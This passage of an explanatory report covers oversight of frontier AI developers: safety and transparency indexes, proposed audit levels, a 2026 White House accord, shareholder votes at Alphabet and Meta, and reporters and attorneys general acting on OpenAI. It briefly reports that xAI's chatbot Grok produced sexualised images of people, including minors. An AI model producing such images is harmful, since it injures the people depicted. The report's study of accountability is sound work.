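| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral AI | Not graded | F (0.33) |

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but its score fell by only 0.03, and the July report lists the same 2.28 score as a C in one place and a C+ in another. The changes at Meta, xAI and DeepSeek are large enough to need explaining. In the first edition, in November 2024, Anthropic received a C and five other companies received a D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

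Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute campaigns for limits on AI and that several of its graders are known for warning about the technology's dangers. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say and has to assume their official reports are true.

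In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their training data, computing power, risk tests and users. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each got 14. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.7 in 2025.

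### Whether the scores changed the companies

The rise in 2024 is the best evidence that scoring AI companies can get them to disclose more. For the 2023 edition, the researchers collected public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to fill in a report, and 14 did. On average, these companies revealed new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators, so much of the rise came from disclosures they made for the index. Some of these disclosures were easy to make, such as confirming that they had not used human workers to create training data. Companies also didn't always keep disclosing the same information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its model's energy use and training computation in 2024 but not in 2025.

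The fall in 2025 is much harder to interpret. The researchers made the test stricter and more up to date, keeping only nine of the old indicators unchanged and adding 55 new ones. Only seven companies sent reports, so the researchers searched for information on the other six themselves. Stanford HAI, which published a summary, warns readers to keep the new criteria in mind. AI21 Labs' silence on energy shows that some companies did become less open, but nobody can say how much of the 17-point fall came from companies disclosing less.

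Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and all five finished in the middle of the ranking. They suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little reason to aim for a high one. If so, an index may push the worst companies towards the average without giving the rest any reason to improve.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The law is a more likely reason than bad grades, because DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had also received poor grades and still had no published framework. The five that published fuller frameworks are all American companies, and SB 53 requires them to publish one.

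Competition evidently explains a change in the other direction better than grades do. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do, which is the opposite of what the graders had wanted.

xAI's drop has at least three possible explanations. The company did not answer the institute's survey, as it had for earlier editions. Graders cited reports that its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexualised images of people, including minors. The new edition also added an indicator on how companies handle serious incidents, so the company might have scored lower even if it had behaved no worse than before.

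Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. He has an obvious interest in thinking so, and the only evidence he offered was that more than half the companies now take part. Still, the survey has given outsiders information they would otherwise lack. OpenAI disclosed in its answers that outside testing of a model finished only "after some period of broad internal use". Firm A's promise covers this same period. No other company explained how its outside testing relates to internal use, and OpenAI did not say which internal tests it had run by then.

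### Audits from the inside

Someone has to look at the company's records to find out whether a test ran. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent experts do this. The experts would check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and whether its practices meet relevant standards. Brundage also launched an institute, AVERI, to develop such standards but not to carry out the audits.

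The auditors would need confidential information that the company cannot safely publish, such as how it trained a model, who approved the release and what staff say in interviews. They would keep trade secrets to themselves and publish their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance:

- **Level 1** is an audit of particular AI systems over a limited time, close to the best outside testing that companies now allow.
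- **Level 2** adds deeper access and looks at how the whole company manages risk. The proposal makes this the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **Levels 3 and 4** aim to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors. Level 4 would be strong enough to support an international treaty, and parts of it need methods that don't exist yet.

A level 1 audit of Firm A's latest model might find nothing wrong with the model and miss that staff had used it too early. A level 2 audit should catch this, because the auditor could compare the test date with the date staff first got access.

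Audits would help outsiders who have money at stake but no technical staff. A pension fund already relies on accountants to check a company's profits, and could rely on a safety auditor when deciding whether to buy shares or how to vote them. A lender could make a level 2 audit a condition of a loan. An insurer could charge less to cover an audited developer, or refuse to cover an unaudited one. All of them would need to know what the auditor had seen, since a clean report on one model is of little use to an insurer who covers the whole company.

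Who chose the auditor also matters, because in Gujarat, auditors whom industrial plants chose and paid often reported polluting plants as clean. Brundage and colleagues want safeguards for auditors' independence. But few people have the skills to audit frontier developers, and many of them have worked for one or hope to.

### The White House Accord

Outside audits are now also part of a political agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety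 Accord*).

The accord itself set no dates. In early December the six companies agreed to some, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By **31 December 2026**, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By **31 January 2027**, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

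These promises are easier to check than those of 2023. In January a reporter can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company without one will have missed a public deadline. But the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could hire a firm on 30 December, show it very little and still meet the deadline.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The government may yet do more. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. In October the administration's AI task force told developers to report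 incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The administration has been less open about its own standards. Fortune (2026) reported that in August the administration declined to publish an AI model evaluation framework it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. If the standard is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company has met it, even when they know what the company did.

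### A duty to find out

Nobody can press Firm A about a missed test they have never heard of. For most outsiders, the duty to press therefore has to start with asking questions, and how much they learn depends on whom they ask.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an outsider sees a 10% chance that a company like Firm A has skipped a promised test. A good grade for the company's published framework leaves the chance at 10%, because the framework reads the same whether or not the test was run. An auditor with full access might find nine out of ten skipped tests and wrongly accuse 2% of companies that ran theirs. A clean report from this auditor would lower the chance to about 1%. If an auditor with poor access found only three in ten skipped tests, a clean report would lower it only to about 7%.

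A company's refusal to say whether it ran its tests is also evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company skipped a test, that 80% of companies that ran their tests would say so when asked, and that only 40% of those that skipped one would answer at all. If the company stays silent, the chance that it skipped a test rises to 25%. If wrongly pressing the company would do a quarter as much harm as ignoring a real breach, an outsider should act once that chance reaches 20%. A company might lie instead, but that could be a second violation of SB 53.

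The enforcement lawyer has the strongest duty to ask, because she can demand records. Subpoenas have already brought out information about OpenAI that the company had not volunteered. If she never asks any developer for its testing records, she can't fairly plead ignorance. The fund manager can't demand anything, but could ask every developer in the fund's portfolio who chose its auditor, what the auditor saw and whether shareholders will see the findings.

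The reporter already has the memo, so it is more useful to ask why the test didn't run and whether other tests were skipped than to ask whether it ran. The subscriber can look up Firm A's grade in a few minutes, but should not treat it as evidence that the company keeps its promises.

Answering a hundred different questionnaires would take up time that safety staff could spend on testing, and some of the answers would help thieves or competitors. Asking Firm A for the date of a test is therefore easier to justify than asking for details of how its model could attack a hospital. Outsiders can share the work by agreeing on one set of questions, or by insisting on one good audit that all of them can use. An outsider who asks, is refused and reports the refusal to someone with more power is not to blame for failing to discover the breach.

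## What investors can do and what they have tried

If Firm A won't say whether its tests ran, the pension fund manager can sell the fund's 0.1% stake, or keep it and complain. The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the terms exit and voice for these options in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and examined how each affects the other. A threat to leave can make a complaint more persuasive, but leaving can weaken voice, as he had seen on the Nigerian railways. The customers who cared most about good service moved their goods to lorries, leaving the railways with those who complained least. The government covered the losses, so managers had little reason to improve. If the funds that care most about AI safety sell their shares in Firm A, it will likewise be left with shareholders who care less.

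### What selling costs a company

When a fund sells shares on a stock exchange, another investor buys them and the company's cash doesn't change. The sale hurts the company only if it lowers the share price enough to make raising new money more expensive.

Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen worked out the size of this effect in "The Impact of Impact Investing" (2021). When some investors refuse a company's shares, the others have to hold more of them than they would like, and they want a higher return for the extra risk. If the shares are about as volatile as the whole market, the result comes to this:

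rise in required return = *m* × *w* × (1 − *ρ*²) × *s* / (1 − *s*)

Here *m* is the extra return that investors expect from shares compared with safe assets, and *w* is the company's fraction of the stock market's total value. *ρ* is the correlation between the company's shares and the rest of the market, and *s* is the fraction of all investors' money held by those who refuse to buy the company's shares. If *ρ* were 1, other shares would be perfect substitutes and the boycott would have no effect.

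Suppose, with invented figures, that *m* is 6%, Firm A makes up 0.5% of the market, *ρ* is 0.6, and investors with a tenth of the world's money refuse its shares. The required return rises by 0.06 × 0.005 × 0.64 × 0.111, or about 0.002 percentage points. If Firm A raised $10 billion, the increase would cost it about $213,000 a year. If its shares were twice as volatile as the market, the cost would be four times as large, or about $850,000 a year.

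That is more than the $300,000 the missed test would cost, so Firm A would have a reason to run the test if all those investors promised to reinvest afterwards. But the fund manager cannot organise investors who hold a tenth of the world's money. A fund that held 0.1% of the world's money and sold alone would cost Firm A less than $8,000 a year. Berk and van Binsbergen estimated that investors who avoid companies on principle would need to hold more than 80% of all investable wealth to raise those companies' cost of capital by one percentage point.

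The formula assumes a market with many other willing buyers. A private company seeking $10 billion has far fewer potential investors, so a refusal can matter more, especially if the company needs the money soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, but had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Anthropic can ignore a low share price for a while, but probably not forever.

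Even a sale that raises a company's financing costs can backfire. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue studied large American companies in "Counterproductive Sustainable Investing" (2023). Heavily polluting companies polluted more per dollar of sales when raising money became more expensive for them. Companies that were already clean hardly changed when it became cheaper, since they had little pollution left to cut. A likely explanation is that a company short of cash keeps its old, dirty equipment running because cleaner equipment takes years to pay for itself.

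Firm A might react in the same way by cutting its testing staff and hurrying its next launch. But a developer with less money can afford fewer chips and may have to train smaller models, which could make it less dangerous. Hartzmark and Shue studied pollution, so their evidence can't show which effect would be larger.

### When voting works better

Hart and Zingales had argued that companies should ask their shareholders what they want. In "Exit versus Voice" (2022), they and Eleonora Broccardo compared the two strategies. In their model, a company can pay to prevent a harm to the public. If most shareholders care about other people even slightly, a vote makes the company pay whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Exit achieves the same result only if everyone cares a great deal.

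Firm A's test, which costs $300,000 and is worth $500,000 to the public, shows why. A saver in the pension fund would lose less than a cent. If she values a dollar in a stranger's pocket at one cent, the net public gain of $200,000 is worth $2,000 to her, so she should vote for the test if there is any chance that her vote will decide the result. She would have to care more about strangers to sell her shares, because she would give up a good investment and hardly affect the company. If most shareholders are purely selfish, they will vote against the test, and selling becomes the better strategy, though it still won't usually achieve the best result.

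The result depends on several assumptions:

- Every share has the same number of votes, and the company does what the majority wants.
- Shareholders own small pieces of many companies, so a cost to one of them barely affects their wealth.
- They know roughly how bad the harm is and what it costs to prevent.
- They vote as if their own vote might decide the result.

Votes at American companies often fall short of these conditions. Most shareholder proposals are only advice to the board, and fund managers usually vote on savers' behalf without asking them.

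### The Alphabet vote of June 2026

Shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, used its annual meeting on 5 June 2026 to press the company. Acting for two individual shareholders, Denise and Gerald Bergman, Zevin Asset Management had filed Proposal 11 to request a board report on gaps in the company's control over customers' data, and on how these could let governments use Google's products for surveillance, censorship or targeting. Zevin cited Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, as an example.

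More than 40 investors joined Zevin. Together they managed $1.15 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, but they held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares. That was 0.05% of the company, which was worth roughly $4.4 trillion. NBIM, the Norwegian fund manager that the OECD contact point had criticised in 2013 for its handling of POSCO, announced that it would also vote for the report.

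Marcela Pinilla of Zevin told Nolan that investors wanted to know whether Google could see how a government used its technology, and whether it would step in if it found misuse. Joshua Brockwell of Azzad Asset Management, another member of the coalition, worried that students were pledging not to work for Alphabet and that the company would lose talented recruits. Even a manager who may consider only financial factors could cite this concern. The investors expected to lose but hoped the pressure would lead to a proper review.

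Alphabet's board recommended a vote against the proposal. It argued in the *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) that another report would duplicate existing ones, such as the company's regular figures on government requests for users' information. Pinilla had asked what governments do with tools they have bought, which those figures don't show.

Proposal 11 won 744 million votes, or 6.01% of those cast, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a financial data company. PRI, a UN-supported investor network, gives 6.03% because it leaves out abstentions. The coalition's $2.2 billion would have bought about 6 million shares, so more than 99% of the support came from other investors.

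Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares carry ten, and its Class C shares carry none. Insiders hold nearly all the Class B shares, and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes. Alphabet doesn't publish results for each class, but one can estimate outside support for the proposal by assuming that all Class B votes were cast against it. Subtracting those 8.36 billion votes from the 12.37 billion cast leaves 4.01 billion, and the 744 million votes in favor are 18.5% of that remainder.

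The proposal therefore could not pass against the founders' votes, but it would also have failed without them. By contrast, a proposal to give every share one vote won an estimated 96% of the outside votes but only 31% of the total.

### What other AI proposals asked for

The table compares some of the AI proposals at three companies' 2026 meetings. The estimates for Meta come from *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter post that removed Mark Zuckerberg's votes from the official count. Amazon has no special class of founders' shares.

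| Company | Request | Votes for | Estimate without insiders | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Report on risks from government use of its products | 6.0% | 18.5% | Misuse and privacy |
| Alphabet | Report on risks from AI training data | 12.2% | 37.6% | Privacy and legal risk |
| Alphabet | Outside assessment of how to reduce AI misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% | Model behaviour |
| Alphabet | Make the audit committee oversee AI | 3.7% | 11.5% | Oversight and human rights |
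| Meta | Report on risks from AI training data | 10.2% | 32.9% | Privacy and legal risk |
| Meta | Assess chatbots' effects on data protection | 6.6% | 21.3% | Privacy |
| Amazon | Report on how AI and data centres affect its climate targets | 18.4% | Not applicable | Climate |

Some of these requests concern safety in a broad sense, but none covers whether a company tested its models for dangerous abilities before staff used them. The misinformation proposal is the closest to a request for an outside audit.

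The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, filed the proposals on training data. In December 2024 it made a similar request at Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, and won about 36% of the vote. That is close to the estimated support its proposals received from outside shareholders at Alphabet and Meta in 2026, which suggests that ordinary shareholders will cast roughly a third of their votes for an AI proposal that asks for a report and points to a clear legal risk.

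Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta has fallen, however, from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, thinks shareholders are reluctant to overrule a board unless someone has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. The mix of requests also changed, so the averages don't prove that investors care less about AI.

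Some investors worry more about whether AI will be profitable. SOC Investment Group, which works with union-linked pension funds, has filed proposals for the 2027 meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, according to its *Artificial Intelligence*. In the Amazon proposal, it asks the company to report how much revenue it needs to earn a normal return on its AI investments. Amazon planned to invest around $220 billion in 2026, and over the previous 12 months it had spent $42 billion more than the cash its business brought in. If such a report showed heavy losses, managers might build less, which could improve safety, or rush out new products to recover the money, which could harm it.

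### Who controls the developers

| Company | Who has control | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, with 52.7% of the votes between them | Win only if the founders disagree |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, with about 61% | Win only with his agreement |
| Anthropic | The founders' company on general votes; a trust for most board seats | Win a general vote only with the founders' agreement |
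| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation that appoints the directors | Negotiate, or appeal to the foundation |

Even large funds are weak under these arrangements. NBIM supported five of the ten shareholder proposals at Meta, according to Universal Asset Owners' *UAO Daily Brief* (2026), and Zuckerberg could outvote it on all of them. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records 1.3 billion votes to end his special shares and 3.6 billion to keep them. Without his votes, the proposal would have won about 85% of the vote.

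Anthropic's arrangements are more complicated. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes five kinds of share:

- **Class A** shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each.
- **Class N** shares have the same financial rights but normally no vote. Their holders are mainly business partners.
- **Class F** is a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A company belonging to the seven founders holds it.
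- **Class T** shares belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can appoint and remove a majority of the directors.
- **Class E** shares let employees vote on a few matters.

The founders' 50.1% lets them outvote all other shareholders on general matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as they stay, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

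Buyers of Anthropic's shares know in advance that the company may put safety ahead of their profits. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. They can therefore lawfully make safety decisions that cost shareholders money. In November, The Irish Times expected Anthropic to become the most valuable public benefit corporation (*After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026). But Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow its development unless the whole industry does.

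OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation. It reorganised in October 2025 on terms it had negotiated with two attorneys general. The reorganisation gave the non-profit OpenAI Foundation about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Later fundraising has changed these percentages. The foundation's power comes mainly from its right to appoint and remove the company's directors, so buying a large stake would not by itself give an investor control.

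At both companies, a few people choose most or all of the board, and they have a duty to consider the public. A fund manager who can't win a vote at Anthropic can still send its trustees evidence about a missed test. The trustees have no shares whose price they might want to protect.

### When outside votes cannot decide anything

The saver in Broccardo, Hart and Zingales votes for the test because her vote might decide the result. Suppose every Firm A share has one vote, and a binding proposal to run the test is likely to get about 50%, give or take five percentage points. The pension fund's 0.1% then has roughly a 0.8% chance of deciding the result. The test is worth $500,000, but rivals undo a fifth of the benefit, which leaves $400,000. The fund's vote is therefore worth 0.008 × $400,000, or about $3,200, to the public.

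If Firm A's founders hold 60% of the votes and oppose the test, an outside shareholder's vote has no chance of deciding the question, however many outside shareholders care about safety. The model then describes an election with one or two voters, whose preferences determine the result.

Alphabet has two such voters, Page and Brin. If Brin supported a proposal that Page and the other insiders opposed, it could pass with about 60% of the Class A votes, assuming everyone voted. Proposal 11 had less than a third of that support. At Meta, an outsider would have to persuade Zuckerberg himself.

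A losing vote can still do some good by showing managers what their shareholders think. Attanayake (2026), in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*, notes that companies can feel pressure to take proposals seriously even though they are not binding. The evidence at Alphabet is thin, though. The analysis of its 2026 meeting suggests that the proposal on AI oversight influenced the company before the vote, because Alphabet set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. But that committee came out of a lawsuit, and the proposal's filers were objecting to changes Alphabet made that same month, when it removed human rights from its committees' written duties.

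### Leverage without votes

Two Michigan pension funds led a suit accusing Alphabet's leaders, including Larry Page and Sergey Brin, of exposing the company to antitrust penalties. In a 2025 settlement, Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance and to create a separate board committee for risk. The suit gave the funds a way to press for changes even though they could not outvote Page and Brin.

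Shareholders have also sued over safety. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people in 2015, Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's case go ahead because the directors appeared to have had no system for monitoring food safety. Boeing's directors settled a similar case for $237.5 million after two crashes killed 346 people. Both suits followed deaths, and a court would probably dismiss a suit over a missed safety test that had caused no loss.

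But a shareholder in a Delaware company can ask to see board minutes if there is a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing, and the reporter's story about Firm A might provide one. If Firm A were a public benefit corporation, Delaware law would also let holders of $2 million in shares sue its directors for failing to balance the public's interests against profit. The pension fund's $500 million stake qualifies, but such a suit would be hard to win because courts accept almost any informed and rational decision by directors who have no conflict of interest.

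Lenders can negotiate terms before they lend. A bank could require Firm A to certify every three months that it had run the tests in its framework, and demand early repayment if the certificate was false. This works best when a few banks provide the whole loan, because thousands of bond investors would find it harder to agree on terms. A pension fund often owns bonds as well as shares, so its manager may have some leverage as a lender too.

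The banks that sell a company's shares to the public could also refuse to handle the sale or delay it. On 21 October 2026 SOC Investment Group asked Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley to postpone Anthropic's share sale. Anthropic filed its prospectus five days later, with Goldman Sachs listed first among the banks. The banks stood to earn fees from the sale, and a bank that withdrew could expect a competitor to replace it.

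Suppliers of chips and computing power are harder to replace. Their leverage comes from contracts, so it matters little that Anthropic's business partners hold non-voting shares. OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 showed how strong such a partner can be. Microsoft provided much of OpenAI's money and computing power but had no seat on its non-profit board. When the board dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Microsoft used its leverage to help reverse the board's decision, but a supplier that earns more when a developer grows may seldom want to use such leverage to slow the developer down.

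Early backers can set terms most easily, since a young company needs their money and has few other offers. They can ask for a board seat, a right to see test results or a promise to let in outside evaluators. Once the company can raise billions from the public, investors have to accept the terms in the prospectus or not invest.

### The rule that puts proposals on the ballot

Proposal 11 reached Alphabet's shareholders because of Rule 14a-8, a federal rule from the 1940s that requires listed companies to include qualifying shareholder proposals in the voting papers they send out. Someone who has held $2,000 of the company's shares for three years can use the rule.

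In September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, its rule on shareholder proposals. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would leave such proposals to state law and each company's own rules. A second change would affect shareholders who let the company's managers vote for them. Unless those shareholders opted out, managers could use more of their votes against proposals raised at the meeting but missing from the company's proxy materials.

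The SEC argues that the rule exceeds the powers Congress granted it, and also gives policy reasons. Supporters of abolishing the rule argue that companies spend time and money answering small shareholders whose requests nearly everyone rejects. Alphabet's results partly support this argument, since nine of the ten shareholder proposals in 2026 received less than 13% of the vote.

Opponents reply that without the rule, a small shareholder would have to pay to contact the other shareholders directly, which few could afford at a company the size of Alphabet. Low results are also weak evidence of what other shareholders think when founders cast most of the votes. The founders' votes also affect which proposals can return, because a company may leave out a proposal for three years if it got less than 5% on its first attempt. The proposal on AI oversight at Alphabet got 3.7% of all votes but an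 estimated 11.5% of outside votes, so it would have easily passed the 5% threshold if only outside votes had counted.

State law may give shareholders much less. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies accept proposals only from holders of at least $1 million or 3% of the voting shares, who must also seek support from holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Proposals that a company wants to exclude may also become less likely to reach a vote, as Amazon's last two meetings suggest. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. The SEC's staff agreed about five, and four of the twelve reached the ballot. The SEC then stopped reviewing most such requests, and in 2026 none of the seven proposals that Amazon tried to exclude went to a vote, according to Glass Lewis. Alphabet tried to exclude only one in 2026 and Meta none, so companies would not all react alike.

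The SEC allowed 60 days for public comment on abolishing the rule, which stays in force unless the commissioners vote to end it. If they do, a fund manager who wants Firm A's shareholders to vote on testing may need Firm A's permission. SOC Investment Group announced its proposals for 2027 on 30 November.

### Whether a nearly powerless investor has a duty

On Caney's argument, a duty to press grows with the power to make a difference. If founders control Firm A, the fund manager has no duty to spend a year and the savers' money on a proposal that can't pass. The manager could do more good by sending evidence to the enforcement lawyer, or to trustees if the company has them.

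Steps that take little effort are justified even if they have only a small chance of doing good. The fund has to vote its shares anyway, so supporting a sensible proposal and publishing the reason takes little extra work. Under the UN Guiding Principles, investors with little leverage should also look for more. They can get it by acting together, because a company would find it harder to put off twenty funds requesting the same board minutes than one.

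Buying shares can give a fund a duty it did not have before, because the argument from complicity and benefit applies to owners whether or not they can outvote other shareholders. Someone who buys new shares from the company also gives it money. In Anthropic's share sale, both the company and some existing shareholders were offering shares, and Anthropic receives only the money paid for the shares it sells itself.

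An investor who knew about the founders' control before buying has a weaker excuse for doing nothing. Someone who lends a car to a reckless friend and agrees not to ask where it's going can't later claim that the trip was none of their business. An index fund that buys every large company automatically has a better excuse, though someone still chose which index it tracks.

It doesn't follow that the fund should refuse to buy, because another investor would probably take the shares at almost the same price, just as another chemist would take George's job. But the manager should ask about testing before buying, while the company still wants something from the fund. A fund that buys Alphabet's Class C shares instead of its Class A shares also gives up its vote and usually saves little money, since the two trade at similar prices.

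## Cases in which reporters and officials acted on a developer

OpenAI has several times changed course soon after a reporter or attorney general acted. Proving that these actions caused the changes is harder than it was in the studies of factories, because OpenAI is a single case and nobody can observe what it would have done otherwise.

A case history can still give some evidence. The order of events can rule out a cause. A lawsuit filed in November can't explain a change made in August, although fear of a lawsuit might. The company's own account also helps, especially if it credits outsiders, because companies usually prefer to say they had planned the change all along. The last step is to look for other causes, such as angry staff or an investor's deadline. For each case below, the questions are who acted, what leverage they had, what changed, and whether it would have changed anyway.

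### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the agreement, could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring without signing, said the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's wealth.

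The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that staff had already been fixing the paperwork for about a month. On 22 May Piper published leaked documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave the company wide powers over former employees' equity. Within about two days OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their equity whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

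Piper could put pressure on OpenAI only by publishing what she knew. This was effective partly because OpenAI competes for a small number of skilled people, who could now read how it treated those who left. Two leaders of its safety research, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had announced their departures days earlier, so staff were already paying attention.

If Altman was right about the paperwork, OpenAI would probably have changed the form for future departing employees even without an article. But he did not say on 18 May that the company would release people who had already signed, and it released them only after the second article. Piper's reporting probably caused the release, or at least sped it up, though some of the pressure may have come from employees who had read it.

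The story depended entirely on insiders, because OpenAI had not published the documents and no law gave a reporter the right to see them. The agreements Piper wanted to expose had kept former employees quiet, and some of her sources risked their equity by talking to her. The release made it easier for others to speak. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks.

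### A broken promise that OpenAI did not repair

In the same week, another reporter exposed a broken promise by OpenAI, with almost no result. In July 2023 the company had pledged to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. On 21 May 2024, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team responsible, which OpenAI had just disbanded, had never received anything close to that share, according to people familiar with its work.

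Five US senators wrote to OpenAI in July to ask whether it would keep the promise. On 1 August Altman wrote on social media that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". OpenAI did not bring back the team. Altman gave no other figures, and the broader wording let the company decide which work counted as safety.

Keeping its promise to release former employees from an agreement cost OpenAI very little, while the fifth of its computing power it had also promised was worth a great deal of money. The release was also easier to check, because any former employee could say whether it had arrived, whereas nobody outside the company could see how it was using its chips.

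### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it set up a business under the charity's control and capped what investors could earn from it, with any profit above the cap going to the charity. In December 2024 it announced a plan to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, in which the charity would own shares but no longer have control.

OpenAI is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. Either could have gone to court to block its plan to restructure. Even a delay would have been expensive, because the Japanese investor SoftBank could halve a planned investment of up to $40 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. The attorneys general therefore had leverage before they filed anything.

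A coalition of more than 60 Californian non-profits asked Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, to protect the assets of OpenAI's charity. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, academics and others published "Not For Private Gain", an open letter urging both attorneys general to keep the charity in control. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control after all. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general's offices.

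The officials also used the review to raise concerns about how OpenAI's products treated users, especially children. Bonta and Delaware's Kathy Jennings wrote to the board about this on 5 September, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Bonta wanted the company to verify users' ages.

On 28 October 2025 both attorneys general announced that they would not oppose the revised plan. Their main conditions were these:

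- The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can demand changes to a model or stop its release.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, and within a year at least one other director of the foundation must be independent of the company's board in the same way.
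- OpenAI must tell the officials before it makes major changes to how it is run.
- It must continue to take steps to reduce risks to teenagers.
- It must stay in California.

California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that these concessions would ensure that charitable assets served their purpose and that OpenAI put safety first.

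Critics still lacked several things they had wanted. Nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation's directors would mostly be supervising themselves. The cap on investors' profits was gone, and so was the charity's claim to everything above it. No independent monitor would report publicly on whether OpenAI kept to the terms, and only the attorneys general could enforce them, at their discretion.

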